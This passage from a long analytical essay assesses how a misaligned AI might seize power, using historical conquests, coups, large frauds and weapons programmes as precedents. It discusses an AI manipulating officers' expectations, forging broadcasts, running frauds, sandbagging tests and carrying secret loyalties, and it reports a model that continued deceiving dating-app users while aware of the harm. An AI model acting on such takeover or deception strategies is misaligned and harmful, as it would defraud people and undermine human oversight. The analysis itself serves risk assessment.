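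### An AI with human allies

The conquest of Mexico works better as a model of an AI helping one side in a human war, and gradually taking control of that side, than of an AI fighting humanity, which it fits poorly. In 2020, Kokotajlo imagined humans with AI advisers defeating humans without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

To take this route, an AI would need to find a faction, such as a government losing a war, that already has a serious enemy, and offer it an ability that it cannot easily get elsewhere. The faction would supply the soldiers, money and legal standing. The AI would not have to beat every army or persuade anyone to betray humanity. An AI well short of superhuman might meet these conditions, and people might even compete for its help.

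Ending up in charge would be harder. The Spaniards had decades of reinforcements from overseas and an epidemic that killed many of their allies. Without something equivalent, an AI would have to stay useful enough that its allies chose not to replace it until it had gained enough control that they could not. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, its allies might also watch for betrayal, because many books and films have depicted AIs turning on people.

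*Myths of military revolution*, a peer-reviewed article, attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and especially to Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states. In Asia, Europeans often prospered for a long time by accepting the authority of rulers they could not defeat. An AI too weak to challenge a government might do the same, so years of obedience would be limited evidence of how it would behave once it was stronger.

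### What carries over to a modern state

Of the conditions that helped the invaders, political division applies most clearly to AI. Modern states have rivals abroad and bitter disputes at home, and some of the people involved would accept help from almost anyone. The invaders' advantage in knowledge applies in part. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it may know far more about its opponents than Cortés did. But developers can also study the model by running it thousands of times in invented situations and reading much of its reasoning. Moctezuma could observe Cortés but could not test him this way. The developers' advantage is smaller when a model can recognize tests, but it does not disappear.

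Taking a ruler hostage would achieve much less today. Atahualpa's subjects obeyed the orders he gave from captivity. Modern constitutions and military commands usually name a successor, and officers would have good reason to ignore a president who spoke under duress or whose voice an AI might have faked.

Other states could also intervene. No outside power came to the Aztecs' defence, and the Incas apparently did not know what had happened in Mexico ten years earlier. A reader of Kokotajlo's piece asked why such takeovers are rare now, when many small countries look vulnerable to a determined company or a larger neighbour. The reader suggested that leading powers might punish the attempt, that people in power may not want the risk, and that the economic gain may be small. The last two reasons might not apply to an AI, but the first would, and an AI that took over one country would reveal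 itself to all the others.

The biggest difference is what an ally can bring. Tlaxcala was an independent state with tens of thousands of experienced warriors, its own food supply and a safe place to retreat to. In most countries today, an opposition party or a discontented region has no army. An AI could find a partner like Tlaxcala in a foreign government or in a country with strong militias. Inside a stable state, almost no one except the government's own soldiers has enough weapons to overthrow it.

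## Coups that succeeded and coups that failed

In a coup, a small group inside the state uses part of the government's own forces to remove the people in charge. The plotters usually control far fewer troops than the government, so they can't count on defeating the rest of the army. They try to convince its officers that the coup has already won and that resistance would only get soldiers killed. An AI might be good at writing messages to persuade them, but officers also look at who is speaking and which troops that person commands.

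*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. The 1953 overthrow in Iran counts despite its foreign backing because Iranians carried it out. Invasions, revolutions and rebel wars do not count. An AI on rented servers could not stage a coup in this sense. It would have to work through people inside the state, or already be there as software that officers and officials rely on.

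### Each officer joins the side he expects to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in several coups, on both sides. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of them told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that an officer's main concern is to avoid a civil war.

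Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) therefore treats a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Suppose that ten commanders each have a battalion near the capital, and that the coup succeeds if at least six of them join. Each commander values being on the winning side at 10 points and being on the losing side at 0. He also prefers the government, which makes backing it worth 2 extra points. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. If he ignores the effect of his own choice, he joins when

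10p > 10(1 − p) + 2, which means p > 0.6

A commander who prefers the plotters by 2 points joins when p > 0.4. Political preferences therefore matter only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, a belief shared by all ten commanders is self-fulfilling. If they all put the chance of success at 30 percent, they stay loyal and the coup fails, even if every one of them wanted it to succeed. If they all put it at 70 percent, they join and the coup succeeds, even if every one of them prefers the government.

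The plotters' task is to bluff officers into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides. Australian Outlook explains that Singh calls this "making a fact". A national broadcast works better than a private call to each commander, because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Singh advises plotters not to waste the broadcast on explaining why their cause is just.

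The same method can defeat a coup. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Singh thinks they had far more force than the loyalists around Boris Yeltsin. According to Orbach, Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became so unsure of their troops that they cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment.

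### Seizing key points

Edward Luttwak's older handbook, *Coup d'État* (2016 edition), treats a coup more like a military operation. The plotters win over or block the units that could intervene. Then, within a few hours, they seize the leader and the places from which the government could respond, such as the broadcasting station, the airport and the main roads. Success depends on secrecy, speed, good intelligence and accurate timing. Singh objects that both sides in a coup want to rule the country without ruining it, so the side that seems to be losing usually gives up before fighting ability decides the outcome.

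Plotters following either Luttwak or Singh would send soldiers to many of the same buildings. Luttwak considers the buildings useful in themselves, while Singh thinks much of their value comes from everyone seeing who holds them. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh says that a parliament building has no tactical relevance but works like a flag.

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) provides some support for Luttwak. In data on coups from 1950 to 2017, plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed, and a separate presidential guard seemed to make capture less likely. But a captured leader can't go on television to say he is still in charge, so the finding also fits Singh's account.

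Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects ideology and civilians. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Emperor Hirohito, whom both sides regarded as divine, then ordered the army to put the revolt down, and it collapsed within days. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. In both cases, officers changed their expectations because they knew other officers would obey the monarch, not because his argument was especially clever.

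### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne compared 14 earlier lists with news reports and found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010. They left out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) extended the count to 2017 for military coups only and required plotters to hold power for ten days. Two other databases cover longer periods. Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* gives totals from one for 1946 to 2025, and the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* runs from 1945 to early 2026.

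| Source of the count | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
| Deccan Chronicle | 1946–2025 | 601 | 299 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies that never became open attempts. If these count as failures, its success rate falls to 41 percent.

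The average covers groups of plotters with very different success rates. Albrecht and colleagues separate elite officers, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, from officers outside the political elite. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts and the others in 29 percent. The distinction depends more on political position than on formal rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel in both of his coups in Egypt, but he counts as an outsider in 1952 and as a member of the elite in 1954, when he was already in the junta.

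Coups have become rarer since the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. The success rate has no such clear trend, although 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. Coups then became more frequent again in Africa. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven there between 2020 and 2025, using the updated Powell and Thyne data. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and expect to revise the whole list substantially.

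*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that the steady success rate of about one-half is poor evidence of how strong governments are. Plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. This may also explain part of the gap between elite officers and outsiders, if generals are able to wait for a better moment. An AI that thought it could soon be shut down might act at much worse odds.

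### Myanmar, Turkey, South Korea and Niger

On 1 February 2021, the day Myanmar's newly elected parliament was due to meet, the army arrested the country's civilian leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, had plotted the coup. The constitution already gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of the ministries responsible for defence and the police. Soldiers only had to follow orders from their usual superiors, and no other armed force in the capital could have stopped them. Albrecht and colleagues class the coup with others in which senior officers act to stop reforms that would weaken them.

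The coup succeeded by the seven-day rule, but governing was much harder. Doctors, teachers, bank staff and civil servants went on strike, and opponents took up arms. The army later lost control of large parts of the country.

The officers who tried to overthrow Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, in July 2016 had tanks, aircraft and a plan that seemed sound. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that soldiers took over the state broadcaster, the news channel CNN Türk and a leading newspaper. The plotters announced that they were in control, but television viewers could see that they weren't. They had failed to capture Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation by phone on live television. The chief of the general staff, whom they had taken hostage, refused to join them. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup.

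Orbach takes this as evidence that a single broadcast no longer settles a coup. Luttwak, in the preface to the 2016 edition of his handbook, also doubts that seizing the radio station gains plotters much. The plotters' position mattered too. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed or fail?* (Aslan, 2020) compares four such attempts, of which the one in 1960 succeeded and those in 1962, 1963 and 2016 failed.

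South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, already held the highest office when he declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. He sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which had the power to lift it. Within about two and a half hours, 190 of the 300 members had entered the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out, but the troops did not do so. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. The court credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

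Powell and Thyne would not count this case, because they exclude *self-coups*, in which a sitting leader seizes powers he does not legally have. The success rates they report therefore can't be used for presidents like Yoon.

Niger provides a close comparison because its presidential guard was on opposite sides of two coups. In July 2023 the guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained the president he was supposed to protect. The army's leaders then backed Tchiani, saying they wanted to avoid fighting within the armed forces.

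On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger tried to remove Tchiani. State media put their number at "hundreds", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that they included frontline troops from the south-west, where jihadists had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses, and apparently junior officers. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that they blocked access to the palace and to state television, which was off the air for about an hour. The presidential guard drove them back from the palace and, with Russian help, retook the air base they had seized. The attackers had a serious grievance that many other soldiers probably shared, but the presidential guard stayed loyal to Tchiani.

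allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports that soldiers in Benin announced on state television on 7 December 2025 that they had taken power, but their coup failed within a day. Senior officers in Guinea-Bissau had carried out a successful coup the week before. In Madagascar, also in late 2025, mass protests became a successful coup when an elite army unit joined them and its commander claimed the presidency.

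### What an AI would have to supply

A current model has most of what it needs to plan a coup. Luttwak's handbook has been on sale for more than half a century, and a model could add maps, duty rosters and a guess at each commander's loyalties. Writing the broadcast is easier. Junior officers can do these things too, yet only 29 percent of their coups succeed, so planning and writing are probably not the main obstacles.

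An AI could also fake a video of the whole general staff announcing its support for the coup, but officers would discount such videos once they knew how easily anyone could make them. The commander in the earlier example puts the coup's chance of success at 30 percent and joins only if something raises it above 60 percent. His odds must therefore rise from 3:7 to above 3:2, so by Bayes' rule, a coup that will succeed must be more than 3.5 times as likely to produce the broadcast as one that will fail. Real service chiefs standing together in public would meet that threshold, because losing plotters can rarely assemble them. Winning and losing plotters can fake a video equally easily, so the ratio for a suspected fake is close to 1 and the commander's estimate hardly changes.

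A forgery could still work the first time, or if it came through a military channel that officers trusted. It might also confuse loyal officers enough to keep them in barracks for a few hours. The delay would help plotters who already held the president, but not an AI with no soldiers.

In Capozza's model, a plotter's influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra people without these add nothing. A thousand more copies of an AI would also add nothing unless they gave it one of the three. Even the outsiders in Albrecht and colleagues' data were officers, and most had some soldiers who would follow them. An AI outside the state would therefore probably need to be more capable than a captain or colonel. It would have to win over at least one commander near the leader without anyone reporting the approach, and that commander would then have to convince the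 others. But he would have his own reasons for acting and might not need the AI afterwards.

### Coups without human supporters

All of this assumes that armies consist of people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI could control robots that replace soldiers. The AI it describes is also better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, above all heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

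*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems in an army, government or company obey one leader. For example, a president might insist that military robots follow his orders as commander-in-chief, and get his way during a crisis because a rival country is deploying its own robots. If nobody has specified what the robots should do when his orders conflict with the law, they may obey him.

*Secret loyalty* is harder to notice. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models covertly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and some would eventually control weapons that the army believed were its own. Auditors might miss the loyalty because the company's models would be more capable than the auditors' own.

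*Exclusive access* means a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. They could use it to hack an army's robots, or to design and build weapons in secret without workers who might report them. They could also have the models do badly on tests on purpose to hide the models' abilities from outsiders.

Robots that obey one person do not have to estimate who will win. If six of the ten battalions in the earlier example consisted of robots loyal to the president, the coup would succeed whatever the other four commanders believed. Robots with the same orders as Yoon's soldiers might have dragged the members out before they could vote. AI systems could also have done much of the work that Myanmar's civil servants and bank staff refused to do. Forethought's main concern is that automation could remove the protection that human reluctance gives a state both during a coup and afterwards.

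In one of the report's scenarios, which needs no robots, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. This is a more effective version of Singh's broadcast, because each officer hears the message from a source he trusts and can guess that his colleagues have heard it too.

Forethought's analysis does not depend on whether the AI is aligned. If developers unknowingly fail to align it, a would-be dictator might stage his coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal to him. According to the report, such a coup might well succeed for a while, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". The AI would not have to recruit anyone, because the dictator would already have replaced the people who could refuse with AI. He would resemble the Tlaxcalans, who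 helped the Spaniards win a war and later lost most of their independence, but he would be far less able to resist.

### Objections to the Forethought report

Much of this is still some way off. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors required AI far more advanced than the systems of the time. AI hacking ability has since advanced a great deal, as the Zero Energy results show, but no army has replaced most of its soldiers with robots. Forethought argues that partial automation could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. This argument is weaker than it looks, because those battalions often won because the rest of the army expected them to. Human officers facing a few robot battalions would still have to decide whether to fight. Some might give up sooner against machines, while others might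 resist harder because they could see the machines were there to replace them.

The leader's own supporters might also refuse to take part. Forethought points out that after the coup he could replace even his closest allies with AI. Capozza, writing about human juntas, argues that officers will not join one they expect to purge them. Allies who expected to be replaced would have the same reason to refuse. This deters them only if they foresee being replaced, and in most of Forethought's scenarios automation spreads for ordinary reasons, such as cost or military competition, long before anyone attempts a coup.

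AI soldiers might be a better safeguard against coups than human ones. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, dividing control of military AI among several people, and buying the systems from several developers. A robot trained this way would not go along with a coup just because it expected the coup to succeed. But copies of a model tend to make the same judgement, so a mistake would affect the whole force at once. The judgement can also be hard. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had violated the constitution. His soldiers had a few hours to decide, and many responded to the uncertainty by moving slowly.

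A leader who wants to seize power could remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but still expects the safeguards to help, because a president cannot change a supplier's terms of service alone and many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance.

Measures against coups can conflict with measures against misaligned AI. Putting all advanced AI development into one government project might reduce racing between companies and make the models harder to steal, but it would also give the few people in charge the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Audits for hidden objectives avoid this conflict, since they could reveal both a model secretly loyal to its company's chief executive and one pursuing its own goals.

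## Large financial frauds

An AI with no soldiers or public office would have to pay for much of what it needed, including servers, equipment and people's help. Hacking can bring in large sums. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts North Korea's theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026 at over $6 billion. Fraudsters instead get people to hand the money over, and much of their work is conversation and paperwork, which a language model can do. The largest frauds give some idea of how much money deception can bring in, how long it can last, and what it depends on besides skill at lying.

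### Five large cases

Bernard Madoff's New York investment firm reported steady profits on trades it never made. Officials and their associates took billions of dollars from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported cash it did not have. OneCoin sold a supposed cryptocurrency that had no real blockchain (the shared ledger that records who owns each coin).

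Prince Group is a Cambodian conglomerate with property, banking and gambling businesses. According to the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), the group also ran at least ten compounds where trafficked workers befriended strangers online and talked them into fake investments. These are allegations, but courts have convicted leading figures in the Madoff, 1MDB and OneCoin cases. The figures below come mainly from prosecutors, company filings and the trustee who recovered money for Madoff's clients.

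| Case | Sum | Time before it came apart | People who knew | What victims trusted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | $17–20 billion in lost deposits; about $65 billion on false statements | At least 16 years, to 2008 | 15 people convicted, not all of whom knew the whole scheme | His standing on Wall Street and his steady returns | Clients asked for about $7 billion at once |
| 1MDB | More than $4.5 billion | About 6 years, to 2015 | Unknown; they included officials and two Goldman Sachs bankers | The Malaysian state, a famous bank and large audit firms | Leaked documents reached journalists |
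| Wirecard | €1.9 billion in missing cash; about €3 billion owed to lenders | About 5 years, to 2020 | Prosecutors first charged three executives; a fourth fled | Clean audits and a place in Germany's main share index | Two banks said the accounts did not exist |
| OneCoin | More than $4 billion | About 3 years, to 2017, despite earlier official warnings | A core group of unknown size | The founder's credentials, and friends who had already bought | Withdrawals stopped and the founder vanished |
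| Prince Group | 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion in October 2025 | About 10 years, to 2025 | Executives, officials and a large workforce | New online friends and fake trading platforms | The United States seized the bitcoin, and Cambodia arrested the founder |

Most of these sums exaggerate what the fraudsters could spend. Madoff's $65 billion existed only on paper, and he used most of his clients' deposits to pay other clients. The people behind 1MDB did have billions to spend, but they spent more than $1 billion of it on bribes.

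The bitcoin seized in the Prince Group case was worth $15 billion partly because the price of bitcoin had risen. The founder, Chen Zhi, had it in his wallets by December 2020, when one bitcoin cost less than $30,000 and the total was worth under $4 billion. Some of it came from bitcoin mining, which prosecutors say he financed with stolen money. The price has fallen since the seizure. *Legal Struggles of Chen Zhi Over Seized Bitcoin* (Miller, 2026) put the value at $8.8 billion in March 2026 and reported that Chen was contesting the seizure in court.

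One of Chen's associates boasted that Prince Group had earned over $30 million a day in 2018 from scams and related business, which would be about $11 billion a year. The best-documented part of the operation, a network in Brooklyn, moved more than $18 million from over 250 victims between May 2021 and August 2022, or about $40,000 a day. Earning $30 million a day would take some 750 networks of that size.

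The seizure set off arrests in several countries. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China (Caixin, *Six Things to Know About the Fall of Cambodia's Cybercrime Kingpin*, 2026). Caixin's *Taiwan Indicts Dozens Linked to Prince Group Cybercrime Empire* (2026) reports that Taiwan charged 62 people and 13 companies. Thairath (2026) reports that in July Chinese prosecutors added a charge of intentional assault, which could bring the death penalty.

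### Reputations and checks

Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, and he ran a genuine trading business alongside the false one. Goldman Sachs raised $6.5 billion for 1MDB by selling the fund's bonds, so investors were relying on the bank and on the Malaysian government. The people behind the fraud also sent money to a shell company with almost the same name as an investment firm owned by Abu Dhabi. OneCoin's founder, Ruja Ignatova, had studied at Oxford and worked for the consultancy McKinsey. People who bought OneCoin earned commissions by recruiting their friends, who trusted them more than they would have trusted her.

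The people responsible for detecting fraud often relied on checks by others. Madoff's auditor was a three-person firm in suburban New York, and its only active accountant later admitted that he had not done real audits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. Its inspector general found in 2009 that a simple inquiry to an outside party would have revealed that he was not trading. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on the company's fraud.

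Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved its accounts for years. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines said that they did not hold the €1.9 billion Wirecard claimed to have there and that the documents showing the deposits were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after announcing that the money was missing. A model could have produced better forgeries, but they would not have helped once someone asked the banks directly. To keep the fraud hidden at that point, an AI would have needed to control the banks' replies or have an accomplice inside the banks.

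Thousands of victims and workers knew about Prince Group's scams, and Chen allegedly relied on protection rather than secrecy. According to the US Department of Justice, he kept a ledger covering hundreds of millions of dollars in bribes and luxury purchases, and his executives paid officials for warnings of police raids. Xinhua's *Prime suspects linked to the northern Myanmar telecom fraud group stand trial* (2026) reports that a family in northern Myanmar used its own military and political influence to set up scam compounds, which prosecutors say took 2.4 billion yuan ($353 million). Better lying would not have replaced the protection that officials and armed men gave these operations.

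### When everyone asks for cash

Madoff's fraud was a *Ponzi scheme*, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Suppose that a fund's statements show clients a total of $20 billion, growing by 10 percent a year, but the fund has only $1 billion in cash and no real investments. If clients withdraw 5 percent of the stated total in a year, the fund must find $1 billion in new deposits to replace the money:

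0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion

On the statements, too, the new deposits offset the withdrawals, so the stated total still grows by 10 percent a year. That total and the deposits needed to keep the scheme going both double about every seven years. If frightened clients start withdrawing at a rate of $3 billion a year and new deposits stop, the cash lasts four months.

This is roughly what happened to Madoff in the 2008 financial crisis. His clients, still unaware of the fraud, needed cash because their other investments were losing money. By the time he confessed, he had only a few hundred million dollars left. An AI running a Ponzi scheme could fail the same way, however convincing its statements were.

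The Prince Group scams did not have to keep their victims satisfied for long. The fake platforms paid out small withdrawals, which made them look genuine. When a victim asked for a large sum, the scammers demanded taxes or fees first and eventually stopped replying. Because the scammers never meant to pay large withdrawals, a rush of requests could not ruin them, but they had to keep finding new victims.

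A fraud's eventual collapse would matter less to an AI that needed the money only briefly. A scheme that is certain to fail in its third year could still pay for six months of preparations, though investigators might trace the payments before the preparations were complete.

### Ordinary frauds by insiders

The five cases are extreme. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of *occupational fraud*, in which people abuse their jobs to steal from their employers. ACFE members investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The sum taken from 1MDB was more than 40,000 times the median loss.

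Only 6 percent of cases involved false financial statements, the method Wirecard used, but those cases had a median loss of $1 million and typically lasted 24 months. Only 5 percent of all frauds ran for more than five years. The data cover only detected frauds, so undetected ones could be larger or last longer.

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $55,000 | 12 months |
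| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months |
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |

Owners and executives took more than nine times as much as employees, probably because they could override controls and fewer people questioned them. An AI agent that processes invoices has the access of a junior employee, so its developer should not assume that it could steal as much as a chief executive. If a company also lets the agent approve payments, the figures for owners and executives become more relevant.

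Groups took more than individuals and went undetected for just as long. Several instances of a model might collude more easily than several employees, since no instance would get a lighter sentence by confessing. But human groups may take more because their members hold different positions, and extra instances with the same access would not have that advantage.

Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, while external audits exposed only 2 or 3 percent. Employees provided 55 percent of the tips, so they helped expose just under a quarter of all the frauds. An AI that replaced a fraudster's staff would remove many of those potential informants. Customers and suppliers, who together provided almost a third of the tips, would still notice missing money.

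An AI could also try to raise a large sum through many small frauds. It would need about 9,600 frauds at the median loss to reach $1 billion. Thousands of instances of the AI could attempt them in parallel, but if they all used similar methods, discovering one fraud could help investigators find the rest.

### What AI already does for scammers

In the scams at Prince Group's compounds, a worker contacted a stranger under a false identity, built trust over days or months, persuaded the victim to send money, and then broke off contact. The first two steps are mostly writing. Two facilities used 1,250 phones to control 76,000 social media accounts, and the instructions recommended photographs of women who were not "too beautiful" so that the profiles would look real.

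A report cited by the Justice Department estimates that more than 350,000 people work in this industry in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Estimates of its annual revenue range from $50 billion to $75 billion, or roughly $140,000 to $210,000 per worker. These numbers are uncertain, but they explain why scammers would want a model that can do the same work without having to be housed and guarded.

An app studio in China has already replaced much of that labour with AI. Anthropic found that the studio had used its model Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personalities sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. At one message a minute, the same output would have taken about 490 full-time workers.

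About a quarter of the profiles were still real people, whom the studio paid. They made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was genuine. Another model suggested replies for these workers to send. The apps charged users for messages and matches, but Anthropic did not report how much the studio earned, so the case is better evidence about labour than about money. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes recognized in its reasoning that users were being harmed but continued in its role.

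Fraudsters may soon not need real people to appear on video calls. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were AI-generated fakes. The fraudsters could copy someone the employee already knew, so they did not have to create a trusted person.

Official figures give only a rough idea of how much AI adds to fraud. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* cites FBI figures showing more than $5.8 billion in reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024. That total does not separate scams that used AI from those that did not, and many victims could not have known whether AI was used. It also excludes unreported losses.

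*Party's over for crypto scammers who went on a spending spree* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that in August 2024 a group of young men tricked one person out of bitcoin worth over $240 million. The Brooklyn network, which took an average of about $72,000 per victim, would have needed more than 3,000 victims to steal the same amount. An AI that could search for wealthy, poorly protected targets might therefore gain more by choosing victims carefully than by sending millions of messages.

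The young men bought fleets of sports cars, and the FBI arrested the alleged ringleader about a month after the theft. Qian Zhimin, who is in prison in Britain for laundering money from a suspected fraud in China, first attracted police attention by trying to buy expensive houses in London. Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case* reports that Chinese prosecutors now want to confiscate nearly 62,000 bitcoin linked to her. An AI would also have to spend the money on something, and buying a warehouse full of computer chips could attract attention in the same way.

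### What still needs a name or a licence

Current models can write the messages, invoices, account statements and websites that a large fraud requires, and can invent a network of companies that looks convincing on paper. These abilities would not have been enough to sell 1MDB's bonds, because large investors buy bonds through licensed banks and want to know which government stands behind them. Wirecard had a licensed bank of its own. Ignatova appeared before thousands of people at Wembley Arena in London, and it would have been harder to attract that kind of following to a fake company with no visible founder.

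Prince Group's own bank and its more than 100 businesses in over thirty countries helped it launder money. Its associates also opened accounts at an American bank. One shell company told that bank to expect about $2 million a month in deposits, but received about $28 million in February 2019. Banks' checks on customers can therefore fail badly, but people signed for those accounts. An AI would need someone to do the same, or a false identity good enough to pass the checks.

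These cases suggest that an AI acting alone could take over most of the work in small scams, but would probably need a human partner for a fraud like 1MDB. The partner might not have to know about the deception. Many OneCoin sellers seem to have believed in the product, and an AI could hire an honest director for a company whose accounts were false. The AI would still face the risk that an honest director could ask questions or a dishonest one could keep the money.

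A misaligned model that already worked as a popular assistant would need a partner less, because users might trust its financial advice for the same reasons they trusted its developer. It could recommend a particular investment to millions of people without inventing any personalities. However, the developer could inspect those conversations more easily than anyone could have inspected Madoff's conversations with investors.

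### Cheaper and safer ways to raise money

An AI might do better by working. If each of the ten thousand programming instances in the earlier example worked around the clock and made a profit of $1 an hour after paying for its servers, the system would earn about $88 million a year:

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $1 = $87.6 million

If an AI ran 10,000 instances around the clock and each made $1 an hour, it would need about 51 years to make the $4.5 billion taken from 1MDB. To make that much in six years, the time the 1MDB fraud took, each instance would have to make about $8.60 an hour. Human programmers charge far more than that, but competitors could rent similar models, which would push prices down towards the cost of the servers. An AI would earn more if it had better skills than its competitors or did not have to pay for its computing. It would also need a way to sign contracts and receive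 payments.

An AI could spend lawful income openly, without laundering it, and no victims would ask the police to find the money. Many frauds end with the authorities seizing whatever is left, so a smaller lawful income could be worth more to an AI that was able to wait.

How much money an AI needs depends on what it plans to buy. The CIA's initial budget for the 1953 coup in Iran was about $12 million in today's money, which the ten thousand instances could earn in seven weeks if each made $1 an hour. The most capable class of hacking operation that RAND describes has a budget of up to $1 billion. One of the largest AI data centres costs tens of billions of dollars. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on its armed forces, and the entire sum stolen from 1MDB would cover about two days of that spending.

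A requirement such as "able to raise $1 billion" is therefore too vague. It should also specify how quickly the AI needs the money, whether it has to spend it in secret, and what the money can buy. An AI that could raise billions might still fail to buy the supporters it needed, as the CIA did in Cuba.

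## State weapons programmes

An AI that could not recruit enough supporters might try to compensate by building a weapon. In many takeover scenarios, it designs a new pathogen or some other weapon of mass destruction. Nobody knows how much research that would take, so people who write about AI risk gauge it by the closest precedents, which are the attempts of states and one religious sect to build such weapons.

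### What the measure counts

The size of a weapons programme can mean its staff, budget, duration, number of factories and laboratories built, or amount of testing, and these measures can give very different impressions of the same programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had 125,310 employees at its peak, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Wellerstein estimates that, because of high turnover, about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. But Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, never had more than a couple of thousand employees.

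The budget was just as lopsided, with about 80 percent going to plants that produced the nuclear material and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, according to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had required scientists but that scientists alone could not have built it. Wellerstein explains Germany's failure similarly. German scientists were not very far behind in understanding the physics, but Germany never came close to producing the material on an industrial scale.

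A programme's size also depends on its purpose. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost at $5 billion per bomb in 1996 prices. But nearly three quarters of the spending seems to have gone on building and equipping a system that could keep making bombs, so an attacker who wanted a single weapon might need a much smaller programme.

### Four programmes compared

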